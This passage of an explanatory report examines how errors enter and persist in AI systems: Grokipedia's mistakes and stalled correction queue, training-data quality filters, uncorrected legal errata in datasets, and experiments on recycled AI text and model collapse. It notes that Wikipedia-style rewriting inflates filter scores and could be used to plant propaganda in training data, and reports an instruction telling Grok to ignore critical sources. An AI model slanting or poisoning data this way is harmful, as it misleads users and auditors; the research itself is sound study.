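Two larger comparisons support the same conclusion. *What did Elon change?* (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia entries, 99.8% of the encyclopedia at the time, and compared their text and citations with Wikipedia's. Indicator describes more than half of the entries as largely following Wikipedia. A smaller group, often on sensitive topics, had been heavily rewritten, with many less reputable sources added. An average over all entries would therefore overstate Grokipedia's reliability on the subjects where readers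 most need a reliable account.

DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* quotes an analysis in which nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on "blacklisted" sources, compared with 2.0% of Wikipedia's. The blacklist is Wikipedia's, so the analysis judges Grokipedia by the rules of the encyclopedia it was built to replace. Wikipedia's editors remove such sources, and Musk rejects their judgement about which sources to trust. The figure is good evidence that the two encyclopedias use different sources, but showing that Grokipedia's entries are false takes further checking.

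DiResta has checked at least one entry, her own. It originally claimed, falsely, that her Stanford team had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election.

### One man's two biographies

Bill Adair, who founded PolitiFact and teaches journalism at Duke University, found two entries about himself in Grokipedia. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) describes one that gave him 19 years in minor league baseball and a short stint managing the Chicago White Sox before he won a Pulitzer Prize for journalism. The entry had merged him with another Bill Adair, a baseball player and coach who died in 2002. The same kind of error affected the publisher in Munich and the doctor in Aachen.

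The other entry was about the right man, and he counted 32 errors in it. Only seven were details that Grok seemed to have made up, such as an award from Manhattan College, so an audit that looked only for invented facts would have missed most of the errors. Both entries carried the "fact-checked by Grok" label.

Adair found 32 errors in his 5,600-word Grokipedia entry and none in his 700-word Wikipedia article. Length explains only part of the difference, because at Grokipedia's rate of one error every 175 words, the Wikipedia article would have had four. Adair knows his own life better than any outside auditor, so he is an excellent judge of one biography, but his findings can't establish an error rate for six million articles.

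He also thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from Grokipedia, which found details on obscure websites and added context that Wikipedia often lacks. The Wikipedia article about him is accurate, but it emphasizes trivial events, plays down larger ones and contains no criticism of his work. None of these faults would show up in a count of errors. An editor could use a model like Grok to search for missing material and then check each item before adding it. This would be much safer than having the model write and approve the entry.

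### Five months without corrections

The Tow Center found that when Grokipedia's review system worked, the median wait for a decision was about three minutes. According to DiResta and Robertson, the system approved 76.5% of factual corrections before it stopped. Neither figure measures whether the decisions were right. The edit logs contain spam and attempts to slant entries alongside real corrections.

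In the summer of 2026, one of the two researchers noticed that some suggestions had been "in review" for more than six weeks. They suspected at first that Grok was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted an update nobody could dispute, which said that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. It also stayed in the queue, next to identical suggestions from other readers.

They then used the site's search box to build a list of over 300,000 popular pages. Of these, 34,519 had at least one suggested edit, and none of the 225,496 suggestions had received a decision in the previous three months. To rule out silent changes, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found the text of every page unchanged. xAI had made no announcement.

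In all, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. People were still submitting about 216 a week on the pages in the sample, or roughly 3,000 between late April and early August. If that average is right, most of the waiting suggestions were submitted before the freeze, so the three-minute median probably left out many requests that never got an answer.

Just thirteen users had made 42.6% of all human suggestions, and one of them had submitted more than 8,000. A frequent contributor wrote on X that someone he identified as an xAI employee had acknowledged his complaint about the delay but couldn't say when reviews would resume.

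The record of past decisions had become unreliable as well. Each suggestion is attached to a passage, and many of those passages disappeared when Grok apparently rewrote the encyclopedia in March. Some earlier approvals then appeared in the log as rejections. Of ten approved edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine are now listed as rejected, although the article seems to include them. An approval rate calculated from the current log would be wrong, and an auditor could discover the error only because the Tow Center had saved an earlier copy.

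Updates resumed in late September. In *Slopopedia lurches back*, the blogger Camestros Felapton (2026) noticed that the encyclopedia now included several deaths since April and Andy Burnham's appointment as prime minister, but still found many errors on less prominent pages. When Adair wrote a month after the restart, his 32 errors were still there.

### Other chatbots cite it

Grokipedia's errors reach people who have never visited it, because chatbots cite it. Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic, checked 13.6 million ChatGPT responses and found that over 263,000, or about 1.9%, cited Grokipedia. A later Ahrefs analysis, which DiResta and Robertson cite, counted roughly 356,000 citations across several AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, or 70 times as many.

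Many Grokipedia entries are copies of accurate Wikipedia articles, so a chatbot that cites one isn't necessarily repeating an error. But Klonick and DiResta (2026) point out in *Invisible Source Skew* that the entries still looked authoritative during the freeze, when no one was maintaining them. Someone who got an outdated answer from ChatGPT might not notice that it came from Grokipedia, and could not have had the entry corrected even if they had.

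It is unclear how many people read the site directly. DiResta and Robertson report an estimated 6.7 million visits to the whole site in June 2026, but also a count of over 83 million views of the Barack Obama entry alone since October 2025. These figures are hard to reconcile unless traffic was once much higher or automated programs account for many of the views.

### Wikipedia's public disputes

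Wikipedia also contains errors, and volunteers of very uneven knowledge decide what stays, but outsiders can see more of the process and do more to correct it. Wikipedia keeps past versions of each article, with the account that made each change and often a reason. Anyone can compare two versions, object on the article's discussion page, or in most cases edit the text. If another editor reverses the change, the reversal is visible too, and the two can argue about sources in public or ask others to step in. A researcher can use these records to measure how long an error survived, without the operator's help.

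The process doesn't depend on one company's software continuing to run, but it has weaknesses. An argument over sources can take far longer than Grok's three minutes, and persistence may count for as much as evidence. Adair says the conflict-of-interest policy prevents him from improving his own article. He can suggest changes on the discussion page, but must wait for a volunteer to agree. The rule stops people from polishing their biographies, but it also keeps the person most likely to spot a factual mistake from correcting it directly.

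Larry Sanger, who helped found Wikipedia and left in 2002, returned in September 2025 with "Nine Theses" on how to reform it, according to Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2025). He objects to the blacklisting of sources, indefinite bans on editors and the anonymity of many of the site's most powerful users. Some of these practices make decisions harder to contest. A reader can see that an administrator settled a dispute but often can't find out who that person is, and a challenge based on a source that editors have ruled out will probably fail regardless of its content. But Sanger could publish his complaints on Wikipedia itself, where its editors could answer them.

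Wikipedia's corrections also depend on people visiting it. Gildersleve (2025) warns that AI tools are taking both its content and its audience. A reader can correct a wrong date on Wikipedia by clicking "edit", but may never see the article if a chatbot gives them the date. If enough readers move to chatbots, fewer will notice Wikipedia's mistakes, including those the chatbots repeat.

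## Measurements of training data: quality filters and uncorrected errors

A chatbot can also repeat a mistake it learned in training, without citing any page. What a model learns depends on which pages its developers collect and keep. The web is too large for people to review beforehand, so developers leave much of that choice to quality filters.

### How a quality filter works

Companies often reveal little about their filters. FineWeb-Edu, a public training dataset, is an exception, because its makers released the pages they started with, the pages they kept and the filter itself. They began with FineWeb, a collection of English web pages containing 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains how they cut it to 1.3 trillion:

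1. Llama 3, a large language model from Meta, read 460,000 randomly chosen pages and scored each from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. The makers trained a much smaller model to imitate those scores on 410,000 of the pages, and tested it on the other 50,000.
3. The small model scored every page in FineWeb. This took 6,000 hours of processor time, and the large model would have needed far more.
4. The makers rounded the scores to whole numbers and kept the pages that scored 3 or more.

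Llama 3 adds up the points one at a time. A page earns the first point if it gives some basic information on an educational topic, the third if it is coherent and introduces ideas from a school curriculum, and the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow. None of the five criteria covers whether the page's claims are true. A clear, well-organised history lesson with the wrong dates could score 4 or 5, unless Llama 3 detected the errors and marked the page down anyway. Clear teaching material is probably more accurate than the average web page, so the score may be indirectly related to truth.

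The small model had an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 test pages. F1 combines precision with the share of good pages caught, and Llama 3's judgments determined which pages counted as good. The score therefore measures how well the small model imitates Llama 3. If precision and the share caught were equal, Llama 3 would have rejected 18% of the pages that the small model kept.

The cut-off matters as much as the scores. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a cut-off of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, four times as many as a cut-off of 3. FineWeb-Edu uses 3, which excludes the other 4.1 trillion tokens, because it gave the best balance of results on standard tests of language models. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) applies the method to Arabic, using the model Qwen2.5-72B to score 100,000 web pages on the same 0–5 scale to build a filter.

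Developers can make truth one of the criteria for quality. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) had a later version of Llama label 500,000 English and French documents as low, medium or high quality. The first of their six criteria was accuracy, meaning factual reliability and the use of credible sources. But Llama judged accuracy using only the page and what it had learned in training. Each label also combined accuracy with grammar, clarity and usefulness, so good writing could offset doubtful facts.

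The small model that learned from these labels read at most 512 tokens of each document, or roughly 400 words, so a correction at the end of a long article would not have affected its score. In a test on 10,000 documents, Llama had given a lower label to 27% of those the small model rated high.

### The same facts in a Wikipedia style

If a filter measures how a page is written, rewriting the page without changing its facts should change the score. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. A language model rewrote each page in the style of a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep every fact, name and date, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. The filter behind FineWeb-Edu and two Nvidia filters called NemoCurator then scored both versions.

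| Filter | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that rose from 2 or below to the cut-off of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column uses the figures from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu, and the paper does not explain the difference. Either figure is large compared with the roughly 9% of FineWeb's text that the filter normally keeps. Average scores also rose in all 26 subject areas that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz examined separately, from science to books and literature.

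One of the pages was a customer's review of a tea with chocolate chips in it. The rewritten version has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and refers to the customer as "a user". Rewriting raised the page's score from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3, so the review would have entered FineWeb-Edu as educational text.

Some of the increase may be deserved, since the scoring instructions reward coherent, well-organised writing, which may well be easier for a model to learn from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also accept that the automatic rewriting must have introduced some inaccuracies. But the tea review contains the same information in both versions, and only one passes. The two researchers warn that someone who wanted to plant propaganda in training data could exploit the effect of rewriting on scores.

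To find where the problem begins, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked master's students to score 100 pages using the same instructions as the large model, Llama 3.1. Three students rated each page, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama's. The small filters therefore seem to have learned from scores that were already too high. The gap does not apply to web pages in general, because the researchers picked pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting and then balanced them across the range of Llama's scores.

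### What filters remove

An older kind of filter doesn't use scores from a large model. Developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good text, such as Wikipedia articles, from ordinary web pages, and keep the pages that look most like the good set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that even this description is misleading. If g is how typical a page is of the good set and w is how typical it is of the ordinary web, an ideal classifier gives it the score

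score = g / (g + w)

Suppose one page has g = 2 and w = 2, and another has g = 1 and w = 0.25. The first is twice as typical of the good set, but it scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.8, because the second is much less typical of the ordinary web. A page can therefore score high mainly because it lacks the features of bad pages.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models on filtered text. As they kept less of the web, the models generally did better on test questions, but with several of the good sets they eventually became worse at predicting text from the good set itself. In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a large supply of good text. A model trained directly on this text scored 50.1%, while a model trained on web pages selected by a second round of filtering to match this text scored 53.8%. They conclude that filters are useful mainly for removing bad text.

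They also tested whether the scores behave like a measure of quality. When they damaged text by shuffling its words, models trained on cleaner text usually predicted the damaged text better than models trained on the damaged text did. This pattern did not appear when they sorted pages by filter score. They suggest that the scores capture something closer to style or subject matter. Such scores make spam and garbled text easy to remove, but a fluent false article has few of the features that the classifier learned to reject.

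Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, made the most direct comparison between a filter's quality scores and truth. They rebuilt the filter OpenAI had described for its 2020 language model, GPT-3, and applied it to 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable. The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.085). If the test used all the articles, that p-value means the shares of the two groups passing any given cut-off would differ by at most about two percentage points. The filter would therefore have been almost useless for keeping unreliable outlets out of the training data, though it might do slightly better on individual claims, since unreliable outlets also publish true articles.

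The same filter did distinguish between groups of writers. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The individual effects were small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a score one percentage point higher, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a much stronger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than pieces about food.

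*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise on a far larger scale, applying ten filters to 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. Some filtered pages for quality and others for whether they were in English. When the researchers used the GPT-3-style filter to remove the lowest-scoring tenth of all pages, they lost 33% of the pages from home inspectors' websites. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of news correspondents' pages remained. One of the language filters was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page linked to Eastern Asia as one linked to Northern Europe, partly because it misclassified the names of people, places and products as another language.

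The filters did not always favour the powerful. Nearly all of them kept more pages by individuals than by organisations, and a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, although developers combine several, so the percentages don't describe any real training set. These filters are also several years old. Newer educational filters change the mix of topics too. FineWeb-Edu contains a larger share of pages about education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share about business, entertainment and travel.

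The home inspectors are a useful example of a false alarm for an auditor, because a home inspector's page may be the best available source on a damp cellar even if it reads like an advertisement. A filter can also remove the evidence for a claim while keeping the claim. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) describes a filter that judges pages line by line and treats bibliographic references as low-quality text. References made up nearly a fifth of the lines its labelling model marked as low quality. Removing them makes sense if the aim is to teach a model fluent prose, but the model is then trained on claims without the sources that would help distinguish well-supported claims from guesses.

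Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that many people don't know their writing is in training data. Lucy and colleagues acknowledge that some writers don't want AI companies to use their work and would be glad if a filter rejected their pages.

### Why developers filter anyway

Filters improve models' scores on the tests that developers use. FineWeb-Edu's makers trained two small models on equal amounts of text, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the score rose from 33% with FineWeb to 37% with FineWeb-Edu, which is a bigger improvement than it looks because guessing would score 25%. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%. A model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu also did about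 as well on MMLU as one trained on 300 billion tokens of the next best public dataset. Henriksson and colleagues found that their line-by-line filter improved results on a test of everyday reasoning, even with up to 25% less training text.

These exams have correct answers, so the higher scores are some evidence that filtering helps a model learn true things. The evidence is weaker than it seems because a filter that selects text resembling school lessons will help with school exams anyway. Godey and colleagues also found that some test questions have leaked onto the web, and that filters tend to give very high scores to pages that contain them. A filtered dataset may therefore hold a larger share of the exam answers than an unfiltered one.

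When Godey and colleagues filtered for good writing instead of educational value, their models did worse on the standard tests than most others of similar size, but an AI judge preferred the text their models wrote. Different filters produce models with different strengths, and a developer who picks a filter by its test scores may not notice what the model does worse.

Removing the filters would not make training data more accurate, since it would let in more spam, advertising and broken text. Developers could keep the filters and have someone check a random sample of accepted and rejected pages for accuracy. Anyone could do this for FineWeb-Edu, because both sets of pages are public. None of these studies did, so it is still unknown how many false pages its filter accepts and how many accurate ones it rejects.

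### Official corrections

Even careful checking of whole pages would miss a single wrong word in a long and otherwise sound document. Such errors are hard to find unless somebody has already listed them. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used three official lists: the European Union's corrigenda, which correct mistakes in its laws; the RFC Editor's register of verified errors in the Internet standards it publishes; and Retraction Watch, a database of papers retracted by scientific journals.

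Gracia searched four public training datasets for the uncorrected text.

| Official list | Dataset | Found in the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections to EU laws | EurlexResources, a legal dataset | 1,989 of 2,082 testable passages still had the error (95.5%) |
| Corrections to EU laws | French and Italian web pages in FineWeb-2 | At least 124 of 1,764 errors (7.0%) |
| Errors in Internet standards | A sample of FineWeb | At least 60 of 2,321 errors (2.6%) |
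| Retracted papers | peS2o, a scientific dataset | About 12,200 of 38,422 papers (32%) |

The 95.5% figure arises because EurlexResources contains the laws as first published, and a corrigendum gives the correct wording without changing the original publication. The EU also publishes consolidated versions that include the corrections, but the dataset's makers did not use them. Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked.

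In a random sample of 100 of the errors, Gracia classified 46 as changing the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Scope is the most debatable of these categories, and without it the number falls to 20. The French version of one directive, for example, required people to keep certain records for at least one year instead of two. One Internet standard allowed a connection to start with a "larger" window of data where the correct word was "smaller".

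A quality filter would hardly help here, because the directive reads equally well with either number and the two versions would get practically the same score. In the web results, 91% of the copied legal errors were on pages outside EU websites, so correcting a law on an official site would leave those copies unchanged.

Retracted papers need more care, because a retraction does not always mean that the findings are false. Where Retraction Watch gave reasons, 27% of the notices mentioned errors or unreliable results, 11% plagiarism and 10% duplicate publication. A model could still learn something true from a plagiarised paper. The lack of a warning is a more serious problem. In a sample of 145 of these papers, 79% had no mention of the retraction anywhere in the dataset, so a model trained on it could not tell a withdrawn medical trial from a sound one. Human researchers often miss retractions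 too. Of 397 retracted papers that Gracia looked up in a citation index, 53% had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction.

### What models answer about corrected text

To test whether the errors appear in models' answers, Gracia wrote 59 questions about serious errors in EU laws and put them to five models without providing any documents. Of the 295 answers, 168 gave neither the original nor the corrected version. The other 127 gave one or the other, and 57 of those (45%) gave the uncorrected version. Only one answer included a statement that the model didn't know.

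With so few questions, the true figure could be anywhere from 31% to 60%, and 45% is close to the 50% expected by chance. But the models agreed more often than independent random guessing would explain. All five gave the uncorrected version on three of the 59 questions. If each model had given it independently at the overall rate of 19% of answers, the expected number of such questions would be about 0.02. The models may have learned from the same texts, or the uncorrected version may have been the more natural guess. A set of questions about passages that never had an error would have helped to separate these explanations, but the test did not include one.

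Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and naming the law made no difference. The four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When Gracia labelled each passage with its date and marked one as a corrigendum, these four chose correctly 99–100% of the time, and the smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

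This task was easy because the label almost stated the answer. But it shows that a model can use a correction once someone attaches it to the text, so a search tool for lawyers or doctors should retrieve the correction along with the document. Gracia only put labels in the question, so we don't know whether labels in the training data would work as well.

Gracia also did not show that the errors in the datasets caused the errors in the answers. One test compared a model trained on legal text, including EurlexResources, with the general model it was built from. Gracia predicted that the legal model would favour the uncorrected passages by at least five percentage points more than the general model. The legal model favoured them slightly less, in 53.0% of pairs compared with 54.6%, and the difference could be due to chance.

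The rest of the study also needs confirmation. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made nearly all the readings and judgements, and other sessions of the same model checked them, so any mistakes it tends to make could have gone unnoticed. Two other AI systems, which could see Claude's classifications, replaced the lawyer who was meant to review them. A law student confirmed the main legal examples and six of the answers, but nobody reviewed the other cases. Six of the study's accuracy checks failed. After one failure, Gracia changed the search rule behind the 95.5% figure, and the new rule passed on a fresh sample of 30. The result for Internet standards depends heavily on which date counts as the date of correction, and a stricter choice leaves two errors instead of 60.

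Gracia published these failures along with the data and wrote down the plan for each step before running it, which makes the study easier to check than most. Gracia also co-founded Loxyn, which developed the measurement tool and sells products for managing business knowledge, and so may profit from concern about the problem. The finding on EurlexResources is the most reliable, because anyone can compare a law in the dataset with its official correction.

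The remedy also takes unusually little work. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, already links laws to their corrections, the RFC Editor publishes a machine-readable register of errata, and the scientific registry Crossref provides data on retractions. Dataset makers could use these records to replace an uncorrected passage, drop it or attach a warning. A warning is often the best choice for a retracted paper, because a model trained without the paper can't flag it as unreliable. Most web pages have no official list of corrections, so this would fix only a small part of the training data, but that part includes legal and medical texts in which a single wrong word can do harm.

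### Musk's plan to rewrite the training data

Besides dropping pages or adding warnings to them, developers could have an AI system correct the text itself, as Elon Musk proposed in June 2025. Ngo (2025), in *Elon Musk says he is using his AI tool Grok*, reports that Musk wanted to use the next version of Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain it on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contain "far too much garbage". According to Business Today (2025), he also invited users to submit "divisive facts" for training, by which he meant statements that are politically incorrect but true.

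Musk had a point about the errors, as the EU laws show. Rewriting web pages before training is not unusual either. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz mention earlier projects that paraphrased web text in the style of Wikipedia to make it more useful. Those projects were meant to change only the style, whereas Musk's plan would have let a model change the claims.

Whether such a rewrite makes a corpus more accurate depends on how many errors the corpus already contains. Suppose that a model corrects 90% of false statements and wrongly changes 1% of true ones into false ones. In a million statements of which 5% are false, it fixes 45,000 and spoils 9,500, so the number of errors falls from 50,000 to 14,500. If only 1% are false, it fixes 9,000 and spoils 9,900, so the number rises from 10,000 to 10,900. These rates are invented, but a model would need to spoil very few true statements to improve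 a source that has few errors.

The new errors would also be harder to find than the old ones. Ordinary sources make different mistakes, so an auditor can often find errors by comparing sources. A single model would tend to make the same change wherever a subject came up. If Grok still denied that Zohran Mamdani was the mayor of New York, for example, a rewrite could delete his office from page after page, and the remaining text would be consistent. Any political slant would be repeated across the text in the same way. According to The Decoder, an xAI employee instructed Grok in February 2025 to ignore sources that described Musk or Donald Trump as spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised. Users could see that instruction's effects in Grok's answers, but a similar instruction during a rewrite would alter the training text, which outsiders couldn't inspect.

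It is unclear whether xAI ever carried out the plan or trained any version of Grok on a rewritten corpus. The closest public equivalent is Grokipedia, whose entries outsiders such as Adair can read and check. To audit a rewritten training corpus in the same way, outsiders would need to see the new text, the original and a record of every change.

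## Experiments on errors that return as input to later systems

Musk's plan would have deliberately fed one model's mistakes into the next. This can also happen unintentionally, because people publish what AI systems write and later systems take it in through retrieval and training.

In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web, finds an AI-written page and answers from it, as ChatGPT does when it cites Grokipedia. A new error can spread this way within hours, but chatbots stop repeating it when the page disappears, unless other pages have copied it. In training, developers collect the page with the rest of the web and train a new model on it, as they collected EU laws with uncorrected errors. This takes months, and deleting the page afterwards doesn't remove what the model has learned.

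### A simple model of recycled errors

A short calculation with invented numbers illustrates what determines whether errors build up. It doesn't estimate anything about a real system.

Suppose that a share r of the text a system takes in is recycled AI output, and the rest is fresh. A share b of the fresh text is false. The recycled text carries over the errors of the previous round, whose false share was x, but someone removes a share d of those errors, and the rewriting adds new errors amounting to a share h. The false share in the next round is then

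x' = (1 − r)b + r[h + (1 − d)x]

After enough rounds x stops changing, and its long-run value is

x = [(1 − r)b + rh] / [1 − r(1 − d)]

The table uses b = 5% and h = 2%.

| Recycled share of text | Long-run false share, no correction | Long-run false share, a fifth of recycled errors removed each round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 6% |
| 90% | 23% | 8% |

Without correction, the long-run share is b + h × r/(1 − r). The fraction r/(1 − r) is the average number of times a piece of text has been through the loop, which is once when r is 50% and nine times when r is 90%. Each pass adds two points. Even weak correction helps a lot when r is 90%, because every pass is another chance to correct the same error.

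The build-up is slow, though. At 90% without correction, the false share rises from 5% to only 6.8% in the first round and takes ten rounds to reach 17%. An auditor who compared two successive rounds could easily miss the increase.

The formula applies new errors even to statements that are already false, and fixing this lowers the 23% to about 19%. It assumes that correction never removes a true statement. It treats all pages as equally likely to return as input, although search engines and quality filters choose among them. It treats fresh text as independent of AI, although the people who write it also read AI answers. It counts every statement as true or false, although many texts report a claim without taking a side.

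Nobody knows the real value of r. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) reports that Graphite, which advises businesses on their visibility in AI search, analysed 65,000 web addresses and found roughly equal numbers of new AI-written and human-written articles. The AI-written share is only a rough guide to r, because an AI-written article can be based on fresh interviews and a human-written one can repeat a chatbot's answer.

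### Passing on an error without endorsing it

Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, tested what happens when AI writers read earlier AI articles. Liu took twelve facts and made a false version of each by changing one detail. For example, one false version moved a 2015 NASA briefing about Mars from Washington to Houston. Four models (versions of GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi) then wrote short articles for a general audience from a set of twelve texts. Their instructions did not mention that some of the texts were wrong.

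Each model wrote two articles a round for five rounds. In every round, six of the twelve texts gave the false version and two gave the correct one. From the third round on, Liu filled two of the remaining places with the previous round's articles in one condition and with outside texts of the same length in the other. Three in four of the outside texts were false.

| Articles in the final round (96 in each condition) | Outside texts | Articles fed back |
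|---|---|---|
| Contain the complete false claim | 85 | 92 |
| Contain it without rejecting it | 70 | 74 |
| Endorse it | 22 | 14 |
| Endorse the correct version | 25 | 22 |

Feeding articles back raised the presence of complete false claims by 7.29 percentage points and lowered their endorsement by 8.33 points. The rise is unlikely to be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 2 to 14 points), but the fall in endorsement could be (its interval runs from a 23-point fall to a 6-point rise). Six of the seven additional articles came from Kimi, so the effect may reflect that model more than AI writers in general.

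An article can decline to endorse an error and still pass it on. In one article about the NASA briefing, the writer reported that "Most community posts place the event in Houston" and then mentioned Washington as the alternative. The writer endorses neither city, so a check for endorsed falsehoods finds nothing wrong. But the next writer still receives the event, the date and the wrong city, and has a reason to mention them because a fair summary covers disagreements. When Liu fed articles back as input, all eight final articles on the briefing presented Houston as a possibility, compared with six of eight without this feedback. The number endorsing the error fell from two to none, so an auditor who scored only endorsement would have recorded an improvement.

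Liu then tested whether removing the false detail from the earlier articles would stop it from spreading. The edit replaced the detail with a vague phrase of the same length, so that most posts "place it in one location", and left the correct version unchanged. Two of the models wrote new articles from the edited and unedited material. Across the twelve facts, 35 of the 48 articles based on unedited material repeated the false claim without rejecting it, compared with 36 of the 48 based on edited material. In a second run, the count was 36 for both.

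The deletion changed little because the outside texts still named Houston, and the writers copied it from them again. Under the formula, removing recycled errors has little effect if most of the fresh text is false. The test may also have missed a modest effect, since fewer than half of the old articles qualified for an edit. In one extra case, which involved a false quotation, the edit stopped GLM in both runs from repeating the claim.

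Liu's writers faced three false texts for every correct one, and 85 of 96 articles contained the error even without feedback. The experiment therefore helps explain why an established error persists, but it can't show how fast a rare one would spread.

### When AI-written pages fill the search results

Liu chose what each writer read, but on the web a search engine makes that selection. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) studied that step in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*. All three work for NAVER, which runs a search engine. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and used Google to collect ten web pages for each. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then combined the originals into twenty more pages per question, written in the style of a website designed to rank highly in search results. The researchers added these pages one at a time and had GPT-5-nano answer the question from the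 top ten results.

They ranked the pages in two ways, with BM25, a standard method based on matching words, and with GPT-5-nano itself.

| AI-written share of all pages | AI-written share of top ten (BM25 / AI ranking) | Correct answers (BM25 / AI ranking) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 68% / 68% |
| 50% | 68% / 76% | 69% / 71% |
| 67% | 81% / 80% | 68% / 70% |

The share of AI-written pages grew faster in the results than in the pool, yet the answers stayed about as accurate. The AI-written pages contained the right answer more often than the originals did (67% versus 52%). Yu and colleagues reasonably worry that stable accuracy hides a loss of independent sources, but their experiment could not have shown errors building up over repeated rounds, because GPT-5-nano wrote every new page from the ten original pages and never from other AI-written ones.

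In another version of the experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote deliberately misleading pages, replacing names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. When these made up two-thirds of the pool, they took 19% of the top ten places under BM25 and almost none under the AI ranking. The answers hardly ever cited them. Accuracy under BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to the misleading pages. But accuracy under the AI ranking varied between 66.6% and 69.0% with practically no misleading pages in the results, so a change of that size may be noise. GPT-5-nano also only had to recognise false pages it had written itself, so it is unclear how well a small model would recognise those by a stronger writer.

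### Ten identical answers

In Graphite's own experiment, reported in *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) repeatedly fed AI text back to models as a source. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from retrieved documents.) They asked models questions such as "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" ten times each, and supplied real web pages that ChatGPT or Google had cited. The model then expanded one of its answers into an article, which they put among the sources before asking again. In other versions, they replaced all the sources at once, or added the articles to a pool and let a search tool choose from it.

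Druck and Smith counted a question as collapsed when all ten answers named the same people or products or, for questions without such a list, when the answers paraphrased each other. By the end, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) had collapsed. This happened with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but not when Druck and Smith left out the self-written articles. In one set of 101 questions, a single self-written article raised the collapsed share from 3% to 23%.

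The models relied heavily on their own work. In an early round of one experiment, they cited a self-written article 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written pages. This was partly because the self-written articles answered the question more directly. Among pages that GPT-5.2 gave top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed to 38% against 13%. Druck and Smith suspect that models prefer their own style or reasoning, but can't tell which.

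These results do not show that the answers became less true, because Druck and Smith excluded questions with one correct answer. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* points out that people want identical answers when they ask what time a store closes. But the experiment does weaken agreement as evidence, because different names survived each of the nine times Druck and Smith ran the streamer question. An auditor who saw only the last round of one run would see the model give the same answer ten times out of ten, and might not realize that chance had helped to pick it.

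Graphite sells advice on AI search, so it benefits if companies worry about which pages chatbots cite. The simulations also added no new outside pages, which pushes the recycled share towards 100%. Axios notes that the simulations don't prove real AI search is collapsing. An AI-text detector classified 42.7% of the pages that ChatGPT cited for these questions in June 2026 as AI-written, up from 38.9% in January. It is unknown how many of those pages came from ChatGPT's own earlier answers, the kind of page that caused the collapse in the simulations.

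### Model collapse

Most research on recycled text concerns training. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model further on Wikipedia text and had it write a new dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated this for nine generations. Given an opening about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled passage about architecture, while the last listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

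Researchers use the term model collapse for the degradation that occurs when each generation of a model is trained on the previous generation's output. Rare material disappears first, and eventually the output bears little resemblance to the original text. Much of this loss is due to chance. A fact that appears in one document in 1,000 will be missing from a random sample of 1,000 documents with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. A model that learns only from that sample can't pass the fact on, so later generations never see it either.

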